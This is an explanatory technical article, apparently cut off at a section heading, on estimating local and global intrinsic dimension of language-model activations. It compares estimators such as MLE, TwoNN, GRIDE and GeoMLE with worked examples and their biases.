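# Local and global intrinsic dimension of language-model activations, and what local estimates predict

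## What local and global intrinsic dimension mean

The intrinsic dimension of a set of data points is the number of independent directions in which the points vary. It can be far smaller than the number of coordinates used to describe each point. For example, a satellite's position on a fixed orbit takes three coordinates to write down, but one number, the distance travelled along the orbit, is enough to identify it. Statisticians have estimated intrinsic dimension for decades. Since about 2019, researchers have applied their methods to neural networks, at first mostly to image classifiers and later to large language models. They hope the shape of a network's internal states can be used to learn how well the network works.

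### Activations, point clouds and the manifold hypothesis

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, studied three openly available language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Each activation in these models is a list of 4,096 numbers, so it is a point in a space whose dimension, called the ambient dimension, is 4,096. Schulte and Rügamer fed each model 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and kept the activation of the last token of each passage, which gave them 10,000 points per layer. Such a set of points is called a point cloud, and most estimates of its dimension use the straight-line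 distances between its points.

The manifold hypothesis is the reason to expect a low intrinsic dimension. A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional analogue that looks flat from close up. The hypothesis holds that real data lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold, possibly a strongly curved one, inside the much larger ambient space. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) estimated dimensions for six language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and always obtained values orders of magnitude below the ambient dimension. A looser version of the hypothesis allows several disconnected manifolds, each with its own dimension. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence for this version from image datasets, where pictures of different classes seem to occupy separate regions. Neither version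 is settled for language models.

Defining intrinsic dimension as the "number of independent directions" also raises a problem for finite datasets. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that a single curve can pass through every point of any finite dataset if there is no limit on how sharply it can twist. By that reasoning, every finite dataset is one-dimensional. They conclude that a finite dataset has no intrinsic dimension. The support of the probability distribution behind the data, roughly the region where new data points could fall, does have one. A dimension computed from 10,000 activations is therefore an inference about texts that nobody fed to the model, and it depends on an assumption about how sharply the unseen surface bends.

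"Intrinsic dimension" also has a second meaning in machine learning. Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021) restricted training to a smaller space of parameter changes and asked how small that space could be before performance on the training objective suffered. Their intrinsic dimension describes a model's parameters or a fine-tuning problem, not a cloud of activations. *Less is More* (2025) distinguishes its own work from theirs.

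### Dimension at a single point

Mathematicians have several definitions of dimension, which all agree on smooth manifolds. The one behind most work on neural networks is pointwise dimension. Take a point x, draw a ball of radius r around it, and write μ(B(x, r)) for the share of all probability mass that falls inside the ball. The pointwise dimension at x is

d(x) = lim (r → 0) log μ(B(x, r)) / log r

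or, in words, the power of r at which the mass in a small ball grows. The three estimators most common in this literature, MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE, all aim at this quantity.

Three simple shapes show why the formula agrees with ordinary usage. Spread probability evenly over a line segment of length 1. A small ball around an interior point covers a stretch of length 2r, so it holds a share 2r of the mass. On a disc of radius 1, the ball cuts out a smaller disc with area πr² from a total of π, a share of r². In a solid ball of radius 1 the share is r³. Each share has the form c·r^d, with c a constant, and taking logarithms gives

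log(c·r^d) / log r = d + log c / log r

As r shrinks, log r goes to minus infinity and the last term vanishes, leaving 1 for the segment, 2 for the disc and 3 for the solid ball.

The last term vanishes slowly, though. On the segment, the formula gives 0.85 at r = 0.01 and only 0.95 at r = 0.000001. Comparing two radii avoids the problem because the constant c cancels. When the radius doubles, the mass inside the ball doubles on the segment, quadruples on the disc and grows eightfold in the solid ball. The estimators in use rely on the same cancellation when they compare the distances from a point to its nearer and farther neighbours.

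The dimension is only the exponent d, so many other properties of the cloud don't affect it. At the straight edge of a sheet, half of the ball is empty, which halves c but leaves d unchanged. Bending the segment into an arc in a space of 4,096 coordinates also leaves d unchanged. Hidaka and Kashyap (2013) show in *On the Estimation of Pointwise Dimension* that the same holds for any distortion that stretches or shrinks short distances by no more than a fixed factor. Uneven density doesn't change d in the limit if the density is smooth, because it is then nearly constant in a small enough ball. The dimension need not be a whole number. It is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63, for the Cantor set, which is what remains after removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on without end.

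Pointwise dimension can also differ from one place to another, in which case a single number for the whole cloud loses information. Suppose half of the probability lies on a segment and half on a disc some distance away. The pointwise dimension is 1 on the segment and 2 on the disc. The Hausdorff dimension, a classical definition for whole sets, is the larger value, 2. The correlation dimension, which measures how the share of pairs closer than r grows with r, is 1, because when r is very small, nearly all such pairs lie on the segment. Both numbers are correct by definition, but neither shows that the cloud is a mixture. Hidaka and Kashyap call this failing of the correlation dimension "dimension blindness", and it was their reason for estimating dimension point by point.

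### Two meanings of "local"

The limit in the definition cannot be computed from real data, because a small enough ball around any activation in a finite sample contains no other activation. Kégl illustrates in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Packing Numbers* that every dataset looks zero-dimensional at that scale. An estimator must therefore use a radius above zero. The analyst usually sets that radius indirectly, by fixing the neighbourhood size k, which is the rank of the farthest neighbour whose distance enters the calculation.

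Once the radius is finite, "local" can mean two things. A per-point estimate is local because it belongs to one point, so each activation gets its own number. A small-scale estimate is local because it is computed from distances that are short compared with the width of the cloud. An estimate can be either of these without being the other. *LIDL* (2022), which introduced another estimator, uses only the first sense to distinguish local methods, which give an estimate at any chosen point, from global methods, which give one estimate for the whole dataset.

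*Less is More* is local in both senses, because each estimate belongs to a single activation and is computed from a small part of the cloud. It takes 60,000 token activations from a language model and estimates a dimension around each one from its 128 nearest neighbours, about 0.2 per cent of the cloud. With 30,000 neighbours, the estimates would be local only in the first sense. Each activation would still get its own number, but that number would summarise half of the cloud, and any two activations would share many of their neighbours.

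Work on language models often reports a dimension that is measured at small scale but covers a whole layer. Baroni and colleagues ran TwoNN, which uses only the distances from each point to its first and second neighbours, over all the activations of a layer, and got one dimension per layer. *Less is More* calls layer-wide figures from an earlier study "global", although according to Baroni and colleagues that study also used TwoNN. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the terms differently in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, the paper behind the best-known claim in this area. They compute an estimate at every point, average over points, and use k to set the scale. A small k gives what they call local dimension, and a larger k gives something "more global". So the difference between local and global may be between points and averages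 in one paper, and between short and long distances in another.

A fixed k also does not correspond to a fixed distance, because the tenth neighbour is close where points are dense and far away where they are sparse. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018), which introduced TwoNN, warns that the scale of a neighbour-based estimate depends on the density of the sample and may not be the scale the analyst cares about.

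### A ribbon with several dimensions

An invented example makes the disagreement concrete. Picture a paper ribbon 1 centimetre wide that winds five times around a column 2 metres across and 2.45 metres high. The ribbon is about 31.5 metres long, and successive turns lie about half a metre apart. Scatter points evenly over it, then shift each point at random by around a tenth of a millimetre in every direction, as slight noise. The ambient dimension is 3. The dimension at a point in the middle of the ribbon depends on the radius of the ball:

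| Radius, before and after doubling | What the ball contains | Growth in mass | Apparent dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.02 mm | a speck of noise | about 8 times | 3 |
| 1 to 2 mm | a flat patch of ribbon | about 4 times | 2 |
| 10 to 20 cm | a length of ribbon, its width now negligible | about 2 times | 1 |

Beyond half a metre, the ball begins to include the neighbouring turns, which together resemble the surface of a cylinder, and the number rises back towards 2.

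The participation ratio, a common measure of linear dimension based on covariance, gives yet another answer for the ribbon, 2.95. It is calculated from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances of the cloud along perpendicular axes. For the ribbon these are about 0.58, 0.50 and 0.42 square metres. The ratio is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. It equals n when n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and it drops below n as those n become unequal (*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, 2025). The ribbon's ratio is close to 3 because the winding spreads it almost equally in all three directions, and the covariance matrix does not show that the ribbon is thin and could be unrolled. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020), which studies an older kind of language network, notes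 that linear measures fail when the manifold is highly non-linear.

All of these figures are correct, but they describe different things. The 3 in the table describes the noise, the 2 describes the paper, the 1 describes the path that the paper follows, and the 2.95 describes the space it takes up. Simulations show the same sequence. Kégl placed 5,000 points on a noisy spiral in a plane and found a dimension near 0 at the smallest scale, 2 at the scale of the noise, 1 above it and 2 again at the scale of the whole spiral. In the doctoral thesis *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), a similar spiral with 20,000 points has an estimated dimension of 2 while the average distance between neighbours is below the standard deviation of the noise. The estimate then falls gradually, and is 1 once that distance exceeds ten times the standard deviation. The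 smallest scale is therefore not necessarily the best one, even though the definition of pointwise dimension takes r to zero. The choice of scale matters more for activations than for a ribbon, because noise in every direction of a 4,096-dimensional space would drive the small-scale dimension towards 4,096 rather than 3.

The estimate also depends on sample size, even when the ribbon and the number of neighbours used stay the same. With 60,000 points on the ribbon, the nearest neighbour of a typical point is about a millimetre away, and an estimator that uses only the nearest neighbours will give roughly 2. With 600 points, the nearest neighbour is a few centimetres away, and the same estimator will give roughly 1. The estimate would rise to 3 only with more than a hundred million points, when the nearest neighbours would lie within the noise.

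### What "predicts alignment" has meant

Yu and colleagues report that models with lower local dimension show stronger representational alignment, which is how well one model's activations predict another model's activations, or human brain activity, when both receive the same input. They tested this on vision models, using brain scans of people looking at photographs. The phrase "predicts alignment" has mostly referred to this kind of alignment, rather than to behavioural alignment, which is whether a model does what its developers and users intend, for instance whether it answers truthfully and declines to help with a crime. Representational alignment does not guarantee behavioural alignment, since two models could have nearly identical activations and both lie. "Predicts" here means only that local dimension and representational alignment are correlated across existing models.

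A geometric predictor would still be useful because most ways of judging a language model need labels, such as answer keys or examples that people have marked as right or wrong. Labels are expensive to collect and sometimes impossible to get. A dimension estimate needs only the activations the model produces on ordinary text. If such estimates were good predictors, an engineer could notice during training, without a labelled test set, that a model had stopped improving or had begun to memorise its examples. A user might also be warned about a false answer when nobody at hand knows the true one.

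According to Yu and colleagues, local dimension tracks similarity between models, similarity to the brain and performance on new images, while global measures fail to capture these effects. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of activations in either vision or language models. The estimates may instead reflect how evenly variance is spread over linear directions, which is a global property. Both positions can be right, because an estimate can be a useful predictor without measuring intrinsic dimension. For language models, it remains unsettled whether local estimates predict anything that a global measure on the same activations would miss and, if they do, whether dimension is the reason.

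## Choosing an estimator

MLE, TwoNN and GRIDE, the usual estimators of local intrinsic dimension, use different neighbour distances and combine points differently, so they can give different values for the same data. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, 2024) compares several estimators on language-model activations from wrong answers to trivia questions. TwoNN gave 15.45, MLE gave 12.43, and GeoMLE, a corrected version of MLE, gave 11.97.

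### MLE: counting neighbours in a growing ball

Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel proposed the maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) in 2004. It is the dimension that makes the observed distances from a point to its neighbours most probable. In a high-dimensional cloud, most neighbours within a given radius lie close to that radius, because most of a high-dimensional ball's volume is near its surface.

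The derivation, which Yin and colleagues restate, starts from an assumption. Near the chosen point, the cloud has dimension d and a constant density ρ, meaning the expected number of sampled points per unit of d-dimensional volume. A ball of radius t has volume V·t^d, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1, so it holds ρ·V·t^d neighbours on average. The derivative of this count is the rate at which new neighbours enter as the radius grows:

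λ(t) = ρ · V · d · t^(d−1)

Levina and Bickel model the entries as a Poisson process, in which the number of neighbours entering during one stretch of growth is independent of the number entering during any other. Suppose N neighbours lie at distances r₁, …, r_N and there are no others out to radius R. For a Poisson process, the log-likelihood of that observation is the sum of log λ at the observed distances minus the expected count inside R:

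log L = N log ρ + N log V + N log d + (d − 1) Σ log r_j − ρ · V · R^d

There are two unknowns, ρ and d. Setting the derivative with respect to ρ to zero gives ρ·V·R^d = N, so the best-fitting density is the one whose expected count equals the observed count. Substituting it back removes ρ, and the terms in V cancel as well:

log L = N log d − N · d · log R + (d − 1) Σ log r_j + constant

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero leaves N/d = Σ log(R / r_j). In practice the analyst fixes the neighbourhood size k instead of the radius. The ball then reaches exactly to the k-th neighbour, with k − 1 neighbours inside, and the estimate is

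d̂ = (k − 1) / Σ log(r_k / r_j), with the sum running over j = 1, …, k − 1

The estimate depends only on ratios of distances, so doubling every distance doesn't change it. Neighbours at nearly equal distances make the logarithms small and the estimate high. The density no longer appears in the formula, but the derivation still assumes it is constant out to the k-th neighbour. A density gradient, a bend in the surface or an edge within that distance breaks the assumption.

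Suppose a point's five nearest neighbours lie at distances 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. The natural logarithms of the ratios of 1.4 to the first four distances are 0.336, 0.241, 0.154 and 0.074, which add up to 0.806. Dividing k − 1, here 4, by this sum gives a dimension of 4.96. Some analysts divide k − 2 by the sum instead, which gives 3.72. With only the first two neighbours, the k − 1 formula gives 1 / ln 1.1, or about 10.5.

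The k − 2 version corrects an upward bias in the k − 1 version. Schulte and Rügamer show in an appendix that, under the constant-density model, each ratio r_j / r_k behaves like an independent random number that falls below u with probability u^d. Each logarithm in the sum then has mean 1/d, so their average is an unbiased estimate of 1/d. Inverting that average overestimates d, because a small average raises the estimate more than an equally unlikely large one lowers it. The k − 1 version is too high by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2) on average, which is a third at k = 5 and under 1 per cent at k = 128. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) gives an unbiased formula for any number of points, which reduces to the k − 2 version for a single point.

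An unbiased estimate at a single point can still be imprecise. The variance that Denti and colleagues derive implies a standard deviation of d/√(k − 3) for such an estimate. At k = 5 this is 71 per cent of the dimension, so estimates of 3.72, 4.96 and 10.5 are all compatible with the same cloud. At k = 128 it is about 9 per cent, but the larger k requires a wider ball, over which constant density is less plausible.

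### Averaging over points

Many studies report one number per layer, so they have to combine the per-point estimates. Levina and Bickel took the arithmetic mean. In a comment published online in 2005, David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani argued for averaging the inverses and then inverting the result, which gives the harmonic mean. For point estimates of 5 and 20, the arithmetic mean is 12.5 and the harmonic mean is 8.

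MacKay and Ghahramani derive their correction from the likelihood. If every point shares one dimension d, the log-likelihoods of the points add up, and maximising the total puts the logarithms from all the points into a single sum in the denominator. This gives the harmonic mean of the pointwise estimates, each computed with k − 1 in the numerator. The harmonic mean converges on d as the number of points grows, whereas the arithmetic mean stays too high by a factor of (k − 1)/(k − 2). At k = 2 this factor is infinite, and the arithmetic mean does not converge because occasionally a point's two neighbours are almost equally distant, which makes its estimate enormous. According to Schulte and Rügamer, researchers now usually use MacKay and Ghahramani's correction.

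The argument assumes that all points share one dimension. If half of a cloud is 5-dimensional and the other half 20-dimensional, the arithmetic mean, 12.5, is the average dimension of a point, while the harmonic mean, 8, gives more weight to the low values. The choice of mean can reverse a comparison between models. A model with estimates of 5 and 20 ranks above a model with estimates of 10 and 10 by the arithmetic mean, but below it by the harmonic mean. A study that compares average local dimension between models should report which mean it used, and ideally show that the other mean gives the same ranking. Using the k − 2 version at each point avoids the statistical bias in the arithmetic mean.

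### TwoNN: two neighbours from every point

TwoNN uses the smallest neighbourhood it can, a point and its two nearest neighbours, so the density has to be constant only out to the second neighbour. It estimates dimension from the ratio q = r₂ / r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances to the first and second neighbours.

Its distribution takes one step to derive. Suppose the second neighbour lies at distance r₂. Exactly one other point lies inside the ball of that radius, and under constant density it is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The ratio exceeds some number s when that point lies within r₂/s of the centre, and a ball of radius r₂/s takes up a share s^(−d) of the volume. So

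P(q > s) = s^(−d)

which is the Pareto distribution with shape parameter d. In a two-dimensional cloud, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for a quarter of the points. In ten dimensions this happens for about one point in a thousand. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* reaches the same law by a longer route, through the volumes of the shells between successive neighbours.

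Taking logarithms gives −log P(q > s) = d · log s, a straight line through the origin with slope d. The original algorithm fits that line:

1. Find r₁ and r₂ for every point.
2. Compute the ratio q for every point and sort the ratios in ascending order.
3. Estimate P(q > s) at each ratio by the share of points with a larger ratio.
4. Discard the points with the largest 10 per cent of ratios.
5. Fit a straight line through the origin to the remaining pairs of log q and −log P, and read off the slope.

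The fourth step matters when a few points lie far from all others. The inventors tested it on 2,500 points in 20 dimensions whose distances from the centre follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Leaving out the top tenth raised the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16. On a uniform 14-dimensional cube, wrapped around to remove its edges, the same step only changed the estimate from 14.09 to 13.91.

Instead of fitting a line, one can maximise the likelihood directly, which gives n / Σ log q for n points, or (n − 1) / Σ log q with the small-sample correction. The uncorrected version is the harmonic mean of the pointwise MLEs at k = 2, so it already uses MacKay and Ghahramani's averaging. The Python package *DADApy* offers the likelihood, the line fit and a Bayesian version. Two papers that both report "TwoNN" may therefore have used slightly different estimators.

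### GRIDE: the same idea with farther neighbours

TwoNN is vulnerable to noise because it uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point. Its inventors suggested discarding part of the data so that the nearest remaining neighbours are farther apart. GRIDE, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, keeps all the points and compares farther neighbours. The analyst picks two ranks n₁ < n₂ and computes q = r_{n₂} / r_{n₁} at every point, where r_k is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour.

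The reasoning behind TwoNN carries over. With the n₂-th neighbour at the edge of the ball, n₂ − 1 other points lie inside it, each equally likely to be anywhere. The volume share of the smaller ball, q^(−d), is then the n₁-th smallest of n₂ − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1. This leads to the density that Denti and colleagues derive:

f(q) = d · (q^d − 1)^(n₂−n₁−1) / ( B(n₂−n₁, n₁) · q^((n₂−1)d+1) ), for q > 1

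where B is the beta function, a normalising constant. Setting n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2 gives back the Pareto law. No formula solves for the most likely d, but the log-likelihood has a single peak, so a computer finds it easily.

Denti and colleagues recommend n₂ = 2n₁. The volume share is then the median of 2n₁ − 1 random numbers, so it lies around one half, and q lies around 2^(1/d). GRIDE in effect measures how much the radius has to grow for the ball to hold twice as many points. In the example with five neighbours, the second lies at 1.1 and the fourth at 1.3, and maximising the likelihood for the ratio of these two distances gives a dimension of about 4.9. As n₁ grows, the share concentrates more tightly around one half, so the likelihoods of different dimensions overlap less. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* illustrates this for dimensions 1, 2, 5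 and 10.

Denti and colleagues tested GRIDE on 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space, with noise added in every direction. The spiral's true dimension is 1. TwoNN gave 2.99, close to the noise's dimension of 3. GRIDE gave 2.70 with the 100th and 200th neighbours, 1.56 with the 250th and 500th, and 0.997 with the 750th and 1,500th. TwoNN applied to a thousandth of the data, or five points, gave 1.71, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.69 to 4.37. GRIDE's interval was 0.002 wide at the largest scale. At the 250th and 500th neighbours it was also narrow, from 1.557 to 1.562, but far from the true value. The intervals account only for sampling error at one scale, so a narrow interval doesn't show that the scale is right.

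GRIDE makes a stricter assumption than TwoNN whenever n₂ is above 2, because its derivation requires the density to be constant out to the n₂-th neighbour, while TwoNN requires this only out to the second. Denti and colleagues describe the assumption as stricter, as does *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024). *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), which applies GRIDE to both kinds of model, instead describes it as relaxing TwoNN's assumption of uniform density. GRIDE relaxes TwoNN's restriction to the smallest scale, not its density assumption. GRIDE also has an advantage over an MLE that pools all points at the same k. The MLE uses every distance out to the k-th neighbour, so nearby points contribute many of the same distances, although the likelihood treats them as independent.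 GRIDE uses only two distances per point, which reduces the overlap.

### Making TwoNN local

TwoNN and GRIDE give one number per cloud, so they can't show whether one activation sits in a more complicated region than another. The MLE can, and *Less is More* found a way to make TwoNN do so as well. Its algorithm has three parameters, M, N and L:

1. Draw M text sequences at random from a dataset and compute the activation of every token in them at one layer.
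2. Remove duplicate activations, then draw N of the remainder at random. These form the point cloud.
3. For each activation in the cloud, find its L nearest neighbours in the cloud.
4. Run TwoNN on those neighbours alone, as if they were a complete dataset, and assign the result to the activation.
5. Average the N results if a single number is needed.

In its main experiments on natural text, *Less is More* uses M = 7,000, N = 60,000 and L = 128.

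L in localised TwoNN does a different job from k in the MLE, although the paper describes L as controlling the locality scale. An MLE at k = 128 uses distances from one centre out to its 128th neighbour, whereas localised TwoNN at L = 128 uses about 128 centres and measures from each only to the two nearest points in the region. Doubling L adds centres and widens the region, but r₁ and r₂ stay the same for most points well inside it. The distance scale depends mainly on how densely the N activations fill the space, so changing it requires changing N. Localised TwoNN needs constant density only around each centre, as far as its second neighbour, but it needs the dimension to be the same across the whole region because it fits a single line to all of it.

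Cutting out a region also creates an artificial edge. A point near the edge may have its true nearest neighbour just outside, but step 4 searches only within the region and so uses a point farther away. The share of points near the edge grows with dimension. The outer tenth of the radius contains 19 per cent of a uniform ball in two dimensions, 52 per cent in seven and 88 per cent in twenty. The edge probably lowers the estimates, because the number of points in a ball that crosses it grows more slowly than r^d. The size of the effect on real activations is unknown. A simple remedy would be to choose the L centres as before but take each centre's r₁ and r₂ from the full cloud.

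Noise also affects the estimates. *Less is More* added random noise to 60,000 activations of RoBERTa, an older language model with 768 coordinates per activation. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate shifted the estimated dimension by more than one. At lower noise levels, the mean of the local estimates stayed fairly stable and varied less than the TwoNN estimate for the whole cloud. *Less is More* recommends comparing changes within one model rather than absolute values between architectures.

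### GeoMLE: extrapolating to zero distance

Gomtsyan and colleagues (2019) took a different approach to the MLE's constant-density assumption. They accept that it fails in any ball of finite size and try to estimate how much the failure costs. In the version that Yin and colleagues restate, the rate at which neighbours enter the ball gains an extra term:

λ(t) = ρ · V · d · t^(d−1) + V · t^d · δ(t)

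Here δ(t) stands for the effect of curvature and uneven density, and the geometry of the manifold limits how large it can be. The distortion of the estimate then depends on the radius and vanishes as the radius goes to zero. Nobody knows δ for real activations, so the method approximates the distortion by a polynomial in the distance to the k-th neighbour:

d̂(k) ≈ d₀ + ζ₁ · r_k + ζ₂ · r_k² + …

To fit the polynomial, the analyst draws several random resamples of the dataset and computes the MLE at the chosen point for a range of k. For each k, they average the estimates and the distances r_k over the resamples and compute the variance of the estimates. A weighted regression then fits the polynomial, giving less weight to estimates with higher variance. The corrected dimension is d₀, the value of the polynomial at distance zero. For instance, if the MLE were 8 at distance 1 and 6 at distance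 2, a straight line through the two points would give a corrected dimension of 10.

GeoMLE estimates the dimension at a single point, but it takes much more computation than the MLE and has more settings, including the range of k and the degree of the polynomial. It also extrapolates beyond the data to distance zero, which magnifies errors in the fitted curve. In a noisy cloud, such as the paper ribbon, the dimension at distance zero is the dimension of the noise.

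### Global measures for comparison

Whether local dimension predicts something that global dimension misses depends on which global measure it is compared with. Four global measures are common, and each leaves out different information.

The participation ratio and the von Neumann entropy both start from the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the covariance matrix. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. The measures are

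participation ratio = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i² = 1 / Σ p_i²

von Neumann entropy = −Σ p_i log p_i

If n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the entropy is log n. Exponentiating the entropy therefore gives a count of directions comparable to the participation ratio. Schulte and Rügamer compute the entropy from the matrix of inner products between centred activations instead of the covariance matrix. This gives the same result because each nonzero eigenvalue's share of the total is the same in both matrices.

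The entropy gives minor directions more weight than the participation ratio does. Suppose one direction carries 90 per cent of the variance and ten others carry 1 per cent each. The participation ratio is 1.23, so the ten minor directions have little effect on it. The entropy is 0.555, which corresponds to 1.74 directions. Both measures are insensitive to curvature. They depend only on the points' variances and covariances, so they can't distinguish a solid ball from separate clusters with the same covariance matrix.

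The correlation dimension, which Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia introduced in 1983, is the slope of log C(r) against log r, where C(r) is the share of pairs closer together than r. With two radii it is

d̂ = ( log C(r_b) − log C(r_a) ) / ( log r_b − log r_a )

Unlike the eigenvalue measures, the correlation dimension handles curved surfaces, provided that the radii are short. Dense regions dominate it because they supply most of the close pairs, so the estimate can obscure a mixture of dimensions. It also needs a lot of data. In a 20-dimensional cloud, halving the radius keeps roughly one pair in a million. A sample of 10,000 points has about 50 million pairs, so even if the larger radius covered them all, only about 50 would remain within the smaller one. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* describes this as a basic limitation of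 such methods, because the number of points they need grows exponentially with the dimension.

The persistent homology dimension comes from topology. Grow a ball around every point at the same speed and record the distances at which separate groups of points merge. These distances, in the simplest version of the method, are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight lines that connects all the points. The dimension comes from how the total length grows with the sample. If n points fill a d-dimensional region, the typical gap between neighbours shrinks like n^(−1/d), so the total length of about n edges grows like n^(1−1/d). The analyst draws subsamples of different sizes, plots the logarithm of the total length against log n, and computes

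d̂ = 1 / (1 − slope)

For points filling a square, four times as many points give a minimum spanning tree twice as long. The slope of log length against log number of points is therefore 0.5, and the dimension is 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. A general version raises each edge length to a power α before adding, and the dimension is then α / (1 − slope). High dimensions are hard to tell apart, because with α = 1 a slope of 0.90 gives 10 and a slope of 0.95 gives 20. The method pools points from the whole cloud into one estimate, so it doesn't show variation between regions. But it uses mostly short edges, which makes it unsuitable as the long-distance side of a comparison between short and long distances.

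### How accurate the estimators are on known shapes

Nobody knows the true dimension of a set of activations, so researchers check estimators on artificial clouds. Yin and colleagues placed 1,000 points on a 10-dimensional sphere and drew another 1,000 from what they call a 20-dimensional "norm", apparently a normal distribution. Both clouds sat in a space of 4,096 coordinates, the ambient dimension of the language model Llama-2-7B. They then repeated the test with noise:

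| Cloud | True dimension | TwoNN | MLE | GeoMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 10 | 8.78 | 8.63 | 8.65 |
| Sphere with noise | 10 | 13.97 | 11.45 | 9.64 |
| Normal | 20 | 17.54 | 15.54 | 20.33 |
| Normal with noise | 20 | 17.81 | 15.72 | 22.36 |

The paper concludes that GeoMLE is generally the most accurate. It was on the noisy sphere and the clean normal cloud, but TwoNN was slightly closer on the other two clouds. The table has one figure per cell and no error bars, so small differences mean little. Noise clearly affected TwoNN on the sphere, raising its estimate by more than 5, but barely changed its estimate on the normal cloud. An older estimator based on nearest-neighbour graphs did much worse, with values between 2 and 9 on the four clouds.

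Activations may have intrinsic dimensions far above 20, where the estimators' errors grow. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of increasing dimension, with 20 datasets for each dimension. TwoNN and MLE both underestimated the dimension, and the gap widened steeply as the true dimension rose. Varying k in the MLE did not remove the bias. When they fixed the true dimension at 50 and varied the ambient dimension, both estimates stayed too low by about the same amount.

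Estimates of high intrinsic dimension tend to be too low because no finite sample can fill a high-dimensional space densely enough for neighbours to be close. Under perfectly constant density, the formulas would be close to unbiased in any dimension. With 5,000 points in a ball of radius 1, a point at the centre has its nearest neighbour at a distance of roughly 0.014 in two dimensions, 0.43 in ten and 0.84 in fifty. In fifty dimensions, even the smallest neighbourhood an estimator can use reaches across most of the cloud, and for the many points near the surface it extends well outside. The count of neighbours then grows more slowly than r^d, and the estimate falls. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021) describe a related difficulty in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*. The expected ratio r₂/r₁ is d/(d − 1), which is 2 in two dimensions, 1.11 in ten and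 1.01 in a hundred, so it barely changes with d when d is high. They recommend treating estimates of high dimension as lower bounds.

That advice holds only for clean data, since noise pushed the sphere's TwoNN estimate above the true dimension. Findings also conflict on the effect of edges. TwoNN's inventors report that it overestimates on cubes and normal distributions, which they attribute to sharp boundaries. Denti and colleagues later found underestimation on uniform cubes with 10,000 points and 2 to 10 dimensions. Their estimates fell further below the true dimension as the neighbourhoods grew, and the smallest neighbourhoods gave the most accurate estimates on average but also the most scattered. The results on balls and on the clean normal cloud agree with the later finding, so it is safer to expect underestimation when noise is low.

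In the simulations, the size of the bias depends on the true dimension and on the noise. Both may differ between the layers or models being compared, so the bias may not cancel in the comparison. Schulte and Rügamer argue that even the ordering of layers by estimated dimension is unreliable. Calibration on synthetic clouds can therefore show whether the code works and the likely direction of error, but it can't supply a correction factor for real activations.

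For individual activations, the MLE with the k − 2 divisor is the simplest starting point, and localised TwoNN is a useful check because it fails for different reasons. For whole layers, GRIDE can be run at several scales, the smallest of which is TwoNN. In both cases, the participation ratio and the entropy take little compute on the same activations, and they are needed as baselines for judging whether a local estimate adds anything.

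| Estimator | What it is local in | Main bias | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | Single points; k sets the distance | Too low in high dimensions; too high at small k with the k − 1 divisor | Comparing individual activations |
| TwoNN | Distance only; pools all points | Too high with noise; too low in high dimensions | One small-scale figure per layer |
| Localised TwoNN | Single points and short distances; L sets the region pooled | As TwoNN, plus lost neighbours at the region's edge | Mapping differences within a cloud; tracking one model over training |
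| GRIDE | Distance only, at a scale the analyst chooses | Too low when the neighbourhood is wide | Seeing how a layer's dimension changes with scale |
| GeoMLE | Single points, extrapolated to zero distance | Unstable extrapolation; can approach the dimension of the noise | Curved or uneven clouds with little noise |
| Participation ratio | Nothing | Counts curvature as extra dimensions; nearly ignores minor directions | Standard global baseline |
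| Von Neumann entropy | Nothing | Counts curvature as extra dimensions; gives minor directions more weight | Second global baseline |
| Correlation dimension | Distance, if the radii are short | Dense regions dominate; needs very large samples | Low-dimensional clouds with many points |
| Persistent homology dimension | Mostly short distances; pools all points | Small errors in the slope become large errors in high dimensions | A check on TwoNN by a different route |

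## Choosing the activations and the neighbourhood size

Before running an estimator, an analyst must choose which activations to collect into a point cloud and how many neighbours to use around each. These choices can reverse a result even when the model and estimator stay the same. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B. Nouns had the higher dimension at nearly every layer when the samples followed natural word frequencies, but prepositions had the higher dimension when the samples had the same number of different words and the same number of activations per word.

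### Three ways to build a point cloud

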